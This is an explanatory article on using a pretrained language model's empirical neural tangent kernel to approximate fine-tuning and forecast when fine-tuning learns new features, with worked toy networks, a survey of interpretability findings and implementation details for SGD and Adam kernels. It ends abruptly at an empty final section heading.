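# Using the neural tangent kernel of a pretrained model to forecast feature learning in fine-tuning

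## How a pretrained model's gradients can stand in for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a particular task. For example, a language model that has learned to predict words from a huge body of text can become a classifier of film reviews after a little more training on labelled reviews. There may be only a few dozen labelled examples, while the model has a hundred million adjustable weights or more. Because so few examples can have only a limited effect, a simpler calculation on the original model might give nearly the same answers as fine-tuning. The neural tangent kernel, a tool from the theory of very wide neural networks, provides such a calculation. It replaces training with a regression whose input variables are the network's gradients.

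Regression with the pretrained model's neural tangent kernel does about as well as fine-tuning on some tasks and much worse on others. Similar performance suggests that the pretrained model already had the features the task needed. If the regression does much worse, fine-tuning may be learning new features, in which case the regression could help forecast feature learning.

### Two ways to fine-tune

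In standard fine-tuning, the engineer adds an untrained classification layer to the pretrained model and trains both on the task. In prompt-based fine-tuning, the engineer adds no layer and instead rewrites the task as filling in a missing word, so that the model's existing word predictions serve as the answer. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, compared the regression with both kinds of fine-tuning in a study of 14 language tasks. For film reviews, their prompt added "It was" and a blank after the review, and the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank determined the answer.

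The model in that study was RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter network pretrained to fill in missing words. With the prompt, it already classified 79% of the test sentences correctly on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 16 examples per class (the "16-shot" setting) raised its accuracy to about 88%.

### Gradient features and the kernel

The model's output on an input x is f(x; θ), where θ is the set of all parameters and θ₀ denotes their pretrained values. For simplicity, we take the output to be a single number, such as the score for one class. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast, and in which direction, the output on x changes as each parameter increases. These numbers, 125 million of them for RoBERTa-base, serve as a description of the input, called its gradient features.

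The empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK, compares two inputs by the inner product of their gradient features:

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), ∇f(x′; θ₀)⟩

"Empirical" means that the gradients come from the actual pretrained weights and not from an idealised infinite network.

A single training step shows why this particular product matters. Suppose the model trains on one example x₁ by plain gradient descent with learning rate η. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the product of two factors. One is the output derivative χ, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output, which is small when the model already answers well. The other is ∇f(x₁; θ₀). The step therefore changes the parameters by −ηχ∇f(x₁; θ₀). To first order, the output on any other input x then changes by

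−ηχ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), ∇f(x₁; θ₀)⟩ = −ηχK(x, x₁).

So the kernel entry for two inputs tells how strongly training on one of them moves the answer on the other.

If the gradient features stay the same from step to step, these changes simply add up. After any number of steps the output on x equals the pretrained output plus a weighted sum of the kernel entries K(x, xᵢ), with one weight for each training example xᵢ. Nobody then needs to run the steps, because a regression finds the weights directly. With squared error and a small penalty σ on large solutions, the answer has a closed form:

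f_K(x) = f(x; θ₀) + K(x, X)[K(X, X) + σI]⁻¹(Y − f(X; θ₀))

Here X contains the training inputs, Y contains their labels, and I is the identity matrix. The last bracket contains the pretrained model's errors on the training examples. The kernel matrices use those errors to correct the model's predictions on new inputs, with more correction for inputs whose gradient features are similar to those of the training examples. For a two-class task in the 16-shot setting, K(X, X) is a 32-by-32 matrix, regardless of how many parameters the model has.

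This predictor is the kernel fit. Textbook versions often leave out the first term, f(x; θ₀), because the output of a randomly initialised network isn't useful. Malladi and colleagues include it because a prompted model may do well before any training. The kernel gap is the fine-tuned model's test score minus the kernel fit's.

### Why a very wide random network keeps its kernel

The derivation above assumed that the gradient features stay fixed. In an ordinary network they change during training, because they depend on the weights. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) found that they effectively stay fixed in fully connected networks with random Gaussian starting weights, as the width of the hidden layers grows without limit. They proved that the kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed function, which depends only on the depth, the activation function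 and the variance of the starting weights, and that the kernel then stays the same throughout training. With squared error, a fully trained network of this kind computes exactly the formula above in the limit as σ goes to zero.

A toy network shows where the stability comes from. Take n hidden units in a purely linear network,

f(x) = (1/√n)(a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)x,

with random weights of variance one. Its output is a straight line with some slope s. Working out the gradients gives the kernel K(x, x′) = k·xx′, where k is the average of aᵢ² + bᵢ² over the units. With many units this average settles near 2, whatever the draw. During training, for the same push from the data, the slope changes at rate k while k changes at rate 4s/n. The slope moves just as fast in a wide network as in a narrow one, but the kernel hardly moves in the wide one. Suppose training takes the slope from 1 to 4, starting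 from k = 2. Then k grows by a factor of √(1 + 15/n). That is 7% for a hundred units and less than a tenth of a percent for ten thousand.

Real nonlinear networks behave similarly. Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks of width 500 and 10,000 for 200 steps. The narrower network's kernel visibly "inflated", while the wider network's kernel stayed almost fixed.

### Why pretrained weights come without a guarantee

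The kernel can be computed at pretrained weights because the formula works for any θ₀, but the proof does not carry over. The averages above converge because the weights are independent random draws and no small group of them determines the output. Pretraining organises the weights, and the output for a given task may well depend largely on a few of them. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), a paper on efficient fine-tuning, cites a proof of the linear approximation for infinitely wide random networks, but only empirical support for pretrained language models.

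Some theorems start from pretrained weights, but they rely on conditions that may not hold in practice. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) prove that the kernel stays nearly constant during the fine-tuning of a sufficiently wide transformer (the architecture behind modern language models). Their proof relies on showing that pretraining ended close to a random starting point, within a distance that shrinks as the network widens. That is hard to reconcile with practice. Malladi and colleagues write that fixed gradient features are "not true in practical pre-training of large models". They avoid the problem by assuming that pretraining has nearly solved the downstream task, which is plausible for some prompts but not for others.

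A kernel can also be stable for reasons other than width. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) showed that a suitable rescaling makes essentially any parametric model train like its linear approximation, provided its output starts close to zero. A prompted language model's output is already informative before fine-tuning, so this result does not directly apply to it.

A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights can also keep a fine-tuned model closer to its linear approximation. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. On SST-2, their strongest penalty cut the distance between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linear approximation from 2.79 to 1.71, but lowered accuracy by about two points. The weakest penalties they tried increased the distance, to as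 much as 3.40. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so whether it stays close to its linear approximation has to be measured case by case.

Before anyone measured this on language tasks, a 2022 result on image recognition gave some reason for optimism. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt found that on several tasks, regression with the kernel at pretrained weights came within 6 percentage points of actual fine-tuning. This result motivated Malladi and colleagues.

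### Kernel behaviour and feature learning

Malladi and colleagues give a name to the situation in which the substitution is legitimate. Training shows kernel behaviour if it meets two conditions:

1. Linearization: at each step, the change in the output is close to its first-order approximation, the inner product of the gradient with the change in the parameters.
2. Fixed features: the gradient ∇f(x; θ) after each step is close to what it was before training.

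Much of the literature calls this the lazy regime. The definition sets no numerical limit on "close". Any smooth network satisfies the first condition if the steps are small enough, so whether a network meets the definition depends mostly on the second.

Each condition has a matching measurement, and both measurements require a model that has already been fine-tuned. The linearization test evaluates the first-order approximation of the pretrained model at the fine-tuned weights and measures how much of the gain from fine-tuning it reproduces. Because the test spans the whole distance from pretrained to fine-tuned weights, changes in the gradient features also affect its result. The kernel distance is the average relative change in the kernel's entries between the pretrained and fine-tuned models.

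Kernel behaviour is usually contrasted with feature learning, in which training changes the network's internal representations. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) studied both in small networks that had to judge whether two inputs were equal. Networks free to change their hidden weights developed a clear internal structure for comparing the inputs, while those held in the lazy (kernel) regime could not and relied on statistical associations that took a large amount of training data to learn.

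The split between "lazy" training and "feature learning" is cruder than it looks, partly because "feature" has competing meanings. Jacot and colleagues had already noted that each hidden activation moves less as the network widens, while their combined movement remains significant. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) measured that combined movement in wide networks, found that it does not vanish, and suggest that the split may be too simple. A claim that a network has learned features is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the measure used.

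### A network with two weights

The smallest version of the toy network has one hidden unit and computes f(x) = a·b·x. It is small enough to run every check by hand, and the checks give different results. Suppose pretraining ends at a = b = 1, so the pretrained model computes f(x) = x.

The derivative of the output is bx with respect to a and ax with respect to b. At the pretrained weights, the gradient features of x are therefore (x, x), and the kernel is K(x, x′) = xx′ + xx′ = 2xx′.

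We fine-tune on a single example, x = 1, with label 1.21 in one case and 4 in the other. The two weights start equal and have equal gradients, so they stay equal. Fine-tuning ends at a = b = 1.1 for the first label and a = b = 2 for the second.

For the kernel fit, set σ to zero. The kernel entry between a new input x and the training input is 2x, and the training input's entry with itself is 2. With label y the formula gives

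f_K(x) = x + (2x/2)(y − 1) = yx.

The fit has exactly the same slope as fine-tuning, 1.21 in the first case and 4 in the second. The kernel gap is zero in both cases.

The linearization test starts from the first-order approximation x + x(Δa + Δb), where Δa and Δb are the changes in the two weights. In the first case, both weights change by 0.1 and the approximation has slope 1.2. Fine-tuning raised the slope by 0.21, and the approximation reproduces 0.20 of that increase, or 95%. In the second case, both weights change by 1 and the approximation has slope 3. It reproduces 2 of the 3 that fine-tuning added to the slope, or 67%.

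For any weights a and b, the kernel is (a² + b²)xx′. It is 2xx′ before fine-tuning and becomes 2.42xx′ in the first case and 8xx′ in the second. The kernel distance, measured as relative change, is therefore 0.21 in the first case and 3.0 in the second.

| | Fine-tuned to slope 1.21 | Fine-tuned to slope 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | a = b = 1.1 | a = b = 2 |
| Slope of the kernel fit | 1.21 | 4 |
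| Slope in the linearization test | 1.20 | 3 |
| Share of the gain recovered | 95% | 67% |
| Kernel distance | 0.21 | 3.0 |

In the first case, all the checks indicate that fine-tuning stayed close to the kernel. Malladi and colleagues chose the cut-offs for their checks by hand: the kernel fit had to reach 90% of the fine-tuned score, the linearized model had to recover half of the gain, and the kernel distance had to stay below 2. By these cut-offs, the network in the second case, with slope 4, passes the first two checks and fails the third.

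The kernel fit is perfect while the linearization test loses a third of the gain because they evaluate the same linear approximation at different weights. To reach slope 4, the linear model has to raise each weight by 1.5. The real network only has to raise each weight by 1, because its output depends on the product of the two and raising one increases the effect of the other. Using the linear model's solution of a = b = 2.5 in the real network would give a slope of 6.25. A good kernel fit shows that the pretrained gradient features can express the solution, but not that fine-tuning changed the weights in the way the kernel describes.

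Kernel distance also has the weakness that it can indicate feature learning when the direction of the hidden representation hasn't changed. The hidden unit in this network computes ax, which is a multiple of x both before and after fine-tuning. Kernel distance still counts the network as having learned features, because every entry of the kernel grew by a factor of four. A kernel fit without a penalty gives identical predictions with either version of the kernel.

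Even a perfect kernel fit doesn't establish what happened inside the model, but a poor fit might help forecast feature learning. Malladi and colleagues call a kernel fit comparable to fine-tuning "necessary but not sufficient" for kernel behaviour. If it is necessary, a fit that falls well short of fine-tuning rules kernel behaviour out. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), a mathematical study of deep linear networks, describes networks that begin in the lazy regime and leave it later because no solution exists within reach of their starting features. Language models are far more complex, and a regression on a few dozen examples can do badly for reasons unrelated to missing features. The question is whether a poor kernel fit can still identify, before training, a task for which fine-tuning will need new features.

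## Deciding what counts as a new internal feature

A forecast of feature learning needs an outcome that someone can check once fine-tuning is over. This is awkward because researchers use the word "feature" for a derivative of the output, for the activity of hidden units, and for a human-readable concept such as "the user has said something false". There are four candidate outcomes:

1. The gradient features change.
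2. The kernel changes direction and not merely size.
3. The hidden activations change.
4. Interpretability methods, which try to work out what a network computes internally, find a feature or mechanism that the pretrained model lacked.

They can disagree about the same network.

### Measuring changes in the kernel and the hidden layers

Kernel distance, the average relative change in the kernel's entries, treats the gradient as the feature. Malladi and colleagues measured it on held-out test inputs. Entries near zero can dominate the average. An entry that goes from 0.01 to 0.1 contributes 9, while one that goes from 10 to 20 contributes 1. Kernel distance also counts it as change when the kernel only grows in scale, as in the earlier example of the two-weight network f = abx.

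Cosine similarity ignores growth. It treats the kernel matrices before and after fine-tuning, K₀ and K₁, as two long lists of numbers and measures the angle between them:

cos(K₀, K₁) = Σ K₀(xᵢ, xⱼ)K₁(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (‖K₀‖ ‖K₁‖)

The sum runs over all pairs of inputs, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. A value of 1 means one kernel is a positive multiple of the other. For f = abx, the cosine stays at 1 throughout training because every entry grows by the same factor.

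To measure how fine-tuning changes hidden activations, a researcher runs the same inputs through the pretrained and fine-tuned models and compares the outputs of one layer. Comparing how the layer relates inputs to each other is safer than comparing individual units, because a unit-by-unit comparison would count reordering the units as change. For each model, the researcher builds a matrix of the inner products between the activations for every pair of inputs, then computes the cosine similarity of the two matrices.

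*TuCo* (2025) subtracts the pretrained layer's output from the fine-tuned layer's output. This isolates the contribution of fine-tuning at each layer without identifying a mechanism, so the difference alone can't distinguish a new mechanism from an old one that has become stronger.

### A perfect kernel fit with a new hidden feature

These measures can disagree even in a network with two inputs and one hidden unit. The hidden unit computes w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the network outputs f(x) = a(w·x). Suppose pretraining ends at a = 1 and w = (1, 0), so the network outputs x₁, while the correct output on the new task is x₂. The inputs are whitened, which here means x₁ and x₂ have the same average square and their product averages to zero. The two points (1, 0) and (0, 1) form the smallest such dataset and can be used for both training and measurement.

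The derivative of the output is w·x with respect to a, and ax₁ and ax₂ with respect to the two entries of w. At the pretrained weights the gradient features are therefore (x₁, x₁, x₂), and the kernel is

K₀(x, x′) = 2x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′.

The hidden unit does not depend on x₂ because the weight w₂ is zero. Changing w₂ would still change the output, so x₂ is already among the gradient features.

That is all the kernel fit needs. The pretrained model's errors on the two training points are −1 and +1, and with σ set to zero the formula gives

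f_K(x) = x₁ + (2x₁/2)(−1) + (x₂/1)(+1) = x₂.

Fine-tuning also reaches x₂, so the kernel gap is zero. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² equal to w₁² + w₂², and it ends at a = 1 and w = (0, 1). The kernel is now

K₁(x, x′) = x₁x₁′ + 2x₂x₂′.

On the two points, the kernel matrix is diagonal, with entries 2 and 1 before fine-tuning and 1 and 2 afterwards. The cosine similarity between the two matrices is (2·1 + 1·2)/(√5·√5) = 0.8, and any other whitened dataset gives the same value. But the hidden unit has switched from computing x₁ to computing x₂, and the similarity between its activations before and after fine-tuning is zero.

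The linearization test doesn't detect this either. Because a ends at its initial value and w changes by (−1, 1), the first-order approximation gives x₁ − x₁ + x₂ = x₂, which is exactly right. The kernel distance, averaged over the nonzero entries, is 0.75.

| | f = abx, slope from 1 to 4 | f = a(w·x), output from x₁ to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel gap | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the gain recovered in the linearization test | 67% | 100% |
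| Kernel distance | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Cosine similarity of the kernels | 1 | 0.8 |
| Similarity of the hidden activations | 1 | 0 |

The network f = a(w·x) passes every check under the cut-offs Malladi and colleagues chose, although its only hidden unit now computes something unrelated to what it computed before. The network f = abx fails the check on kernel distance, although its hidden unit still computes a multiple of x. Kernel distance therefore misclassifies both networks if new features are judged by hidden activations.

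The cosine of the kernels ranks the two networks correctly, but 0.8 looks like a small change for a unit whose content has been entirely replaced. The change would look even smaller if the network also had an output bias. The derivative of the output with respect to that bias is 1 for every input, so the bias would add 1 to every entry of both kernels and raise the cosine on the two points to 0.93. Therefore, no fixed cut-off for the cosine would suit all networks.

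A kernel fit can use anything that a small change in the weights would produce, even if no hidden unit currently computes it. A small kernel gap is therefore weak evidence that the hidden features will not change.

### What interpretability studies find after fine-tuning

Interpretability researchers mostly look for new structure in one of two ways. Some compare the model's circuit for a task, the set of components that together perform it, before and after fine-tuning. Others train a single dictionary of concepts on the activations of both models and look for entries that only the fine-tuned model uses.

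Comparing circuits can produce a number for scoring a forecast. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tries to predict a fine-tuned model's mechanisms from the pretrained weights, and scores each prediction by its overlap with the 50 components that have the largest causal effect in the fully fine-tuned model.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) report a case of reuse in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They studied why language models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is B", and traced the behaviour to a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. In three models, resetting eight heads to the outputs they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8%.

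To test whether post-training had built this circuit, Gupta and colleagues copied some of the base model's weights for these heads into the aligned model, which still followed hints almost as often. This test is limited because the copied heads still received their input from the aligned model's other layers. The team also fine-tuned a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints. In chat format, it then followed hints at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads, which had been identified in a separately tuned model from the same base, undid 54% to 73% of the switches. A little fine-tuning had therefore changed behaviour substantially, largely through heads that already existed.

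Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found apparently new structure using a crosscoder, a dictionary trained jointly on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Each entry has one strength for a given input but two directions, one in each model's activations. An entry counts as "chat-only" if its direction in the base model has shrunk to nearly zero length.

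The usual way of training a crosscoder penalises the length of the directions, which can shrink the base model's direction for a concept to zero even though the base model contains that concept. Minder and colleagues obtained 3,176 chat-only entries this way, and most of them failed their checks. They then trained a version that drops the penalty and keeps only the most active entries. Most of its chat-only entries passed, and they included entries for requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own experiences.

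These entries also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues selected the entries most specific to the chat model, added their contributions to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a response, the half ranked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while the other half closed 6%. Minder and colleagues say they can't tell a new concept from an old one that now responds to different inputs. About 40% of the chat-only entries respond mainly to the special markers that separate the turns of a chat, so some of the novelty may come from the chat format.

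The choice of task may explain part of the disagreement between such studies. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2-small on a "greater-than" task, in which the model completes a sentence about an event by giving an end year later than the start year. The pretrained model already had a working circuit for this task, and the circuit after fine-tuning was similar. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) chose mathematical tasks on which the pretrained models did poorly, and new circuits emerged, mostly through changed connections between components. A link between poor starting performance and new circuits would help a forecaster, because starting performance can be measured before fine-tuning. But the two studies used different tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of starting performance.

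The training method also matters. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards. At the peak score on the new task, reinforcement learning kept 15.8 percentage points more of the base model's circuit. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, found a similar contrast using crosscoders. Most features stayed shared with the base model, but supervised fine-tuning added many specialised ones. Their crosscoders used the kind of penalty Minder and colleagues criticise, so they may have overcounted the new features. If the contrast is real, a forecast based only on the task and the pretrained model will be incomplete.

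Dictionary methods can also miss new features, so failing to find one isn't good evidence that there is none. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several of these methods on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have particular behaviours. A variant that reserves space for features not shared by the original and fine-tuned models found a relevant feature in all ten cases. Two versions of the method that Minder and colleagues recommend succeeded on five and four of the ten.

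A measured difference can also come from the random seed rather than the task. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) mapped which dictionary features tend to be active together in Qwen3-1.7B, another small language model. Supervised fine-tuning changed about 6% of the strongest links in this map, while models fine-tuned the same way with different random seeds differed from each other by about 3.6%. After preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the models differed from the base model barely more than they differed from each other across reruns.

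Chen and colleagues recommend judging any before-and-after difference against reruns of the same training. A handful of reruns gives only weak statistical assurance. With four reruns, and the base model treated as one more run, the chance of a false alarm can be as high as one in five, however large the difference. Chen and colleagues got inconsistent results from a causal test of the changed links, and they claim only that the structure moved, not that the mechanism changed.

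### The dispute over features in the kernel regime

The LessWrong post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* argues that, by definition, no feature learning can happen if the kernel stays fixed throughout training. (GP stands for Gaussian process, a related description of very wide networks.) By a feature, the post means something that an individual neuron in the middle of the network comes to represent, such as a curve or a cat.

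In an infinitely wide network, each neuron changes by a vanishing amount during training. A neuron that detects cars would therefore have to exist among the random starting weights, which is extremely unlikely. Training on an earlier task can't create one either, because it only shifts the starting point of the regression on the next task. The post concludes that fixed-kernel models can't explain transfer learning, in which training on one task makes another easier to learn.

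A commenter objected that useful features are often combinations of many activations, which might change even if no single neuron does. The starting point can also matter, because many solutions can fit a small training set. The post's author conceded that some combinations do change, and then claimed only that a fixed kernel does "the minimal amount of transfer learning possible". Suppose two tasks both depend on recognising eyes. Starting from the solution to one helps with the other only if eyes push the answer in the same direction in both. If the second task's labels were reversed, starting from the first solution would make learning it harder.

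The author also cited a study that compared ordinary training with regression on the network's own kernel. The regression was 0.5% less accurate on handwritten digits (MNIST), 13% less accurate on small photographs (CIFAR) and 18% less accurate on a subset of ImageNet. This fits the idea that harder tasks need features a fixed kernel can't supply, though a difference in accuracy doesn't show which features were missing.

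The argument against fixed kernels concerns kernels taken at random weights. A kernel taken at pretrained weights comes from a network whose features have already changed during training. *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, a later forum post, makes this point about kernels computed after training. So the argument doesn't rule out that a kernel fit can use what the model learned in pretraining, but it does support the narrower claim that the fit can't acquire gradient features the pretrained model lacks.

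St-Arnaud and colleagues define the feature as the whole last hidden layer, including how similar its activations are for different inputs, rather than neuron by neuron. They argue that the best-known demonstration of fixed features relied on a special case with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. For networks with at least two hidden layers and a standard nonlinearity, they prove that the similarity between two inputs' activations changes during training even as the width grows without limit.

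The experiment is less convincing than the proof. The total change in the last hidden layer averaged 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000. The largest change in any single neuron was much smaller, but it rose from 0.10 to 0.14 when in theory it should shrink as width grows, so these networks may not have been in the kernel regime. The proof also shows only that the layer changes, while the question in the LessWrong post was whether such changes help with another task.

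Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, uses "feature" for a property of the input that a person can interpret, such as whether the next word is a verb. Lin looks for these properties in the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. Each eigenvector assigns one number to each input, and kernel regression learns the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues fastest. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025), a particle-physics paper, calls these eigenvectors "learnable features" because the output never moves along directions with an eigenvalue of zero.

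Lin began with a small network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 29. Such a network solves the task using sines and cosines of each number, and then of their sum and difference. After training, the 56 leading eigenvectors matched the sines and cosines of the separate numbers almost perfectly, scoring 27.5 out of 28 for one of the two numbers. The next 56 matched those of the sum and difference, scoring 26.5 for the sum. Random vectors scored about 1.8.

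The match with the separate numbers was present before training, because the input encoding builds it into the kernel. Lin suggests that one could perhaps have predicted the network's use of waves from the start. The match with the sums was small at first and grew as the network learned to generalise. The starting kernel thus predicted some of the features the trained network used, but not the ones that combine the two numbers.

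Lin then studied Gemma-3-270M, a pretrained language model. The leading eigenvectors identified 13 of 14 grammatical properties better than principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation in a model's activations. For nouns, the eigenvectors scored 0.994 and principal component analysis scored 0.964, where 0.5 is chance.

Lin's networks trained outside the kernel regime and the kernel only reflects what they had learned, so these results don't show that a fixed kernel can learn features. The results are also correlational, since Lin didn't test whether changing an eigenvector's pattern changes the model's behaviour. The Gemma experiment examined one finished model, so it doesn't show whether a new leading eigenvector appears when fine-tuning adds a feature.

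## Computing the kernel and fitting it to a task

A kernel fit should use the same set-up as the fine-tuning run it stands in for. Otherwise, the kernel gap will partly reflect differences in set-up. The steps below mostly follow those of Malladi and colleagues, who have published their code and precomputed kernels.

### From the prompt to the gradients

Computing the kernel starts with choosing the prompt and the label words, because changing either one changes every gradient. For TREC, a dataset of questions classified by answer type, the prompt puts a blank and a colon before the question. The label words are "Description", "Expression", "Entity", "Human", "Location" and "Number".

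The next choice is which output to differentiate. In prompt-based fine-tuning, it is the label words' scores in the blank, before the model converts them to probabilities. The loss would be a poor choice, even though fine-tuning differentiates it. The loss gradient includes the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, so it nearly vanishes on examples the model already answers well, and computing it for a test input requires the label.

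In standard fine-tuning, the output is the score from the new classification layer. The rest of the model affects this score only through that layer, so a randomly initialized layer would make the gradient features partly random. Malladi and colleagues therefore first train the new layer alone, then start from the trained layer.

The gradient should cover exactly the parameters that fine-tuning will change. The kernel is a sum with one term per parameter, so leaving out a layer removes that layer's terms. If layers have different learning rates, each layer's terms must be multiplied by that layer's rate.

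There are two ways to compute the kernel entries. One is to run a backward pass for each input, store the gradients and take their inner products. The other is to use a Jacobian-vector product, a kind of forward pass that gives the rate at which the output changes as the parameters move in a chosen direction. If that direction is ∇f(x′), the result for input x is the kernel entry ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩, computed without forming ∇f(x). Malladi and colleagues used a mix of backward and forward passes with the functorch library, which PyTorch now includes as torch.func.

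Each kernel entry depends only on two inputs, so the same kernel can be reused for many fits. In *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each training example helps, which requires fits on many subsets of the data. They computed the kernel once and selected the rows and columns for each subset. The same method would show, with little extra compute, how a kernel fit improves with more examples.

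### From the kernel to a prediction

Malladi and colleagues add the kernel's correction to the pretrained model's output, while Wang and colleagues omit that output and regress directly on the labels.

Keeping the pretrained output creates a problem because its scores can be much larger than the labels, which are usually "one-hot", with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose the scores for a positive review are 8 for "great" and 6 for "terrible". A regression towards (1, 0) would cut the correct answer's lead from 2 to 1. Multiplying the labels by 10 changes the target to (10, 0) and increases the lead to 10. Malladi and colleagues tried factors of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and infinity. Using an infinite factor amounts to ignoring the pretrained output, because the output is negligible next to very large labels.

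To set the penalty σ, Malladi and colleagues tried 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 times the kernel's largest eigenvalue, so that the choice doesn't depend on the kernel's overall scale. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that the penalty is inversely related to the number of training steps. Gradient descent corrects errors along the kernel's leading eigenvectors first, so a strong penalty acts much like stopping early. The closed-form solution applies to squared error. For their symmetric kernels, Malladi and colleagues instead found the weights by gradient descent on a logistic loss, a standard loss for classification.

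The label scale and the penalty were chosen on a separate validation set with as many examples per class as the training set. A two-class, 16-shot task therefore has only 32 validation examples for choosing among 25 settings. Each example changes accuracy by about 3 percentage points, so ties are likely. Fine-tuning had a separate search over batch sizes, learning rates and stopping times. Some of the accuracy gap between the kernel and fine-tuning may therefore come from luck in the two searches.

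A two-class task needs only one output, such as the difference between the two label words' scores. With C classes, each class has its own score and gradient, and training on one class's score can change another's. Malladi and colleagues treat each combination of example and class as a separate row, so N examples give a CN × CN kernel. TREC has six classes, so with 64 training examples per class, N is 384 and the kernel is 2,304 × 2,304. Dropping the entries that connect different classes would leave six 384 × 384 matrices, but the fit could no longer use relationships between classes. The predicted class is the one with the highest final score.

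### Kernels for SGD and for Adam

The kernel ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩ describes plain gradient steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes these steps on one or a few random examples at a time, so it has the same kernel. Language models are more often trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. It divides a running average of the parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient.

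Early in training, with a small learning rate, the gradient hardly changes between steps. Both averages then reflect nearly the same gradient g, and g/√(g²) is just the sign of g. Adam therefore begins by moving every parameter up or down by about the same amount. For a step on one example x′, the sign-based update is

−η sign(χ∇f(x′)) = −η sign(χ) sign(∇f(x′)),

where the sign applies to each entry separately. To first order, the output on x changes by

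−η sign(χ)⟨∇f(x), sign(∇f(x′))⟩.

The inner product in this expression is the asymmetric sign kernel. Malladi and colleagues prove that it describes training with sign-based updates whenever that training shows kernel behaviour. In their experiments, fine-tuning with sign-based updates scored about as well as fine-tuning with Adam, and sometimes better. This supports using sign-based updates to approximate Adam, though similar scores don't show that the parameters took similar paths.

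The kernel is asymmetric because one input contributes its whole gradient and the other contributes only the signs of its gradient's entries. Suppose a model has two parameters, with ∇f(x) = (3, 1) and ∇f(x′) = (1, −2).

| Kernel | K(x, x′) | K(x′, x) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD: ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩ | 1 | 1 |
| Asymmetric sign: ⟨∇f(x), sign(∇f(x′))⟩ | 2 | −1 |
| Symmetric sign: ⟨sign(∇f(x)), sign(∇f(x′))⟩ | 0 | 0 |

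Under sign-based updates, a step on x′ that raises the output on x′ also raises the output on x, but a step on x that raises the output on x lowers the output on x′. Ordinary kernel regression can't represent this asymmetry because it requires a symmetric kernel.

Malladi and colleagues tried two ways around the problem. The first was a symmetric sign kernel, which counts the parameters on which the two gradients agree in sign and subtracts those on which they disagree. This kernel works with ordinary regression but no longer describes a sign-based update. The second was to keep the asymmetric kernel and use a special solver, which gives each training example one weight for its gradient and another for the signs of its gradient. The solver produces two predictors, and they kept the one that uses the test input's whole gradient, as the derivation requires.

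Even the asymmetric kernel is exact only for steps on single examples, because in a batch the optimiser takes the sign of the summed gradients. If both output derivatives are 1, the two gradients above add up to (4, −1), with signs (+1, −1). If the output derivative for x′ falls to 0.25, the sum is (3.25, 0.5), with signs (+1, +1), so the second parameter moves the other way. A fixed table of pairwise entries cannot reproduce this reversal. Under SGD, the same change would only shrink the contribution of x′ to a quarter.

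Littwin and Yang (2023), in *Adaptive Optimization in the ∞-Width Limit*, showed that this is a general feature of optimisers like Adam. In very wide networks, the kernel for such an optimiser depends nonlinearly on the derivative of the loss, so a fixed kernel can't describe training. Yang and Littwin (2023), in the follow-up *Tensor Programs IVb*, then replaced the kernel with a nonlinear function that turns a batch's errors into changes in the output. For Adam, this function also depends on the errors from all earlier steps. Malladi and colleagues used batches of 2, 4 or 8 in their Adam runs, so both of their sign kernels are approximations.

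The gradient features stay effectively fixed in this limit, even though there is no fixed kernel. A sign kernel can therefore fail to match Adam even without feature learning, because it models the optimiser badly. Also fine-tuning with SGD gives a cleaner comparison, and SGD's scores with a prompt were within 4 points of Adam's.

### A kernel gap caused by the solver

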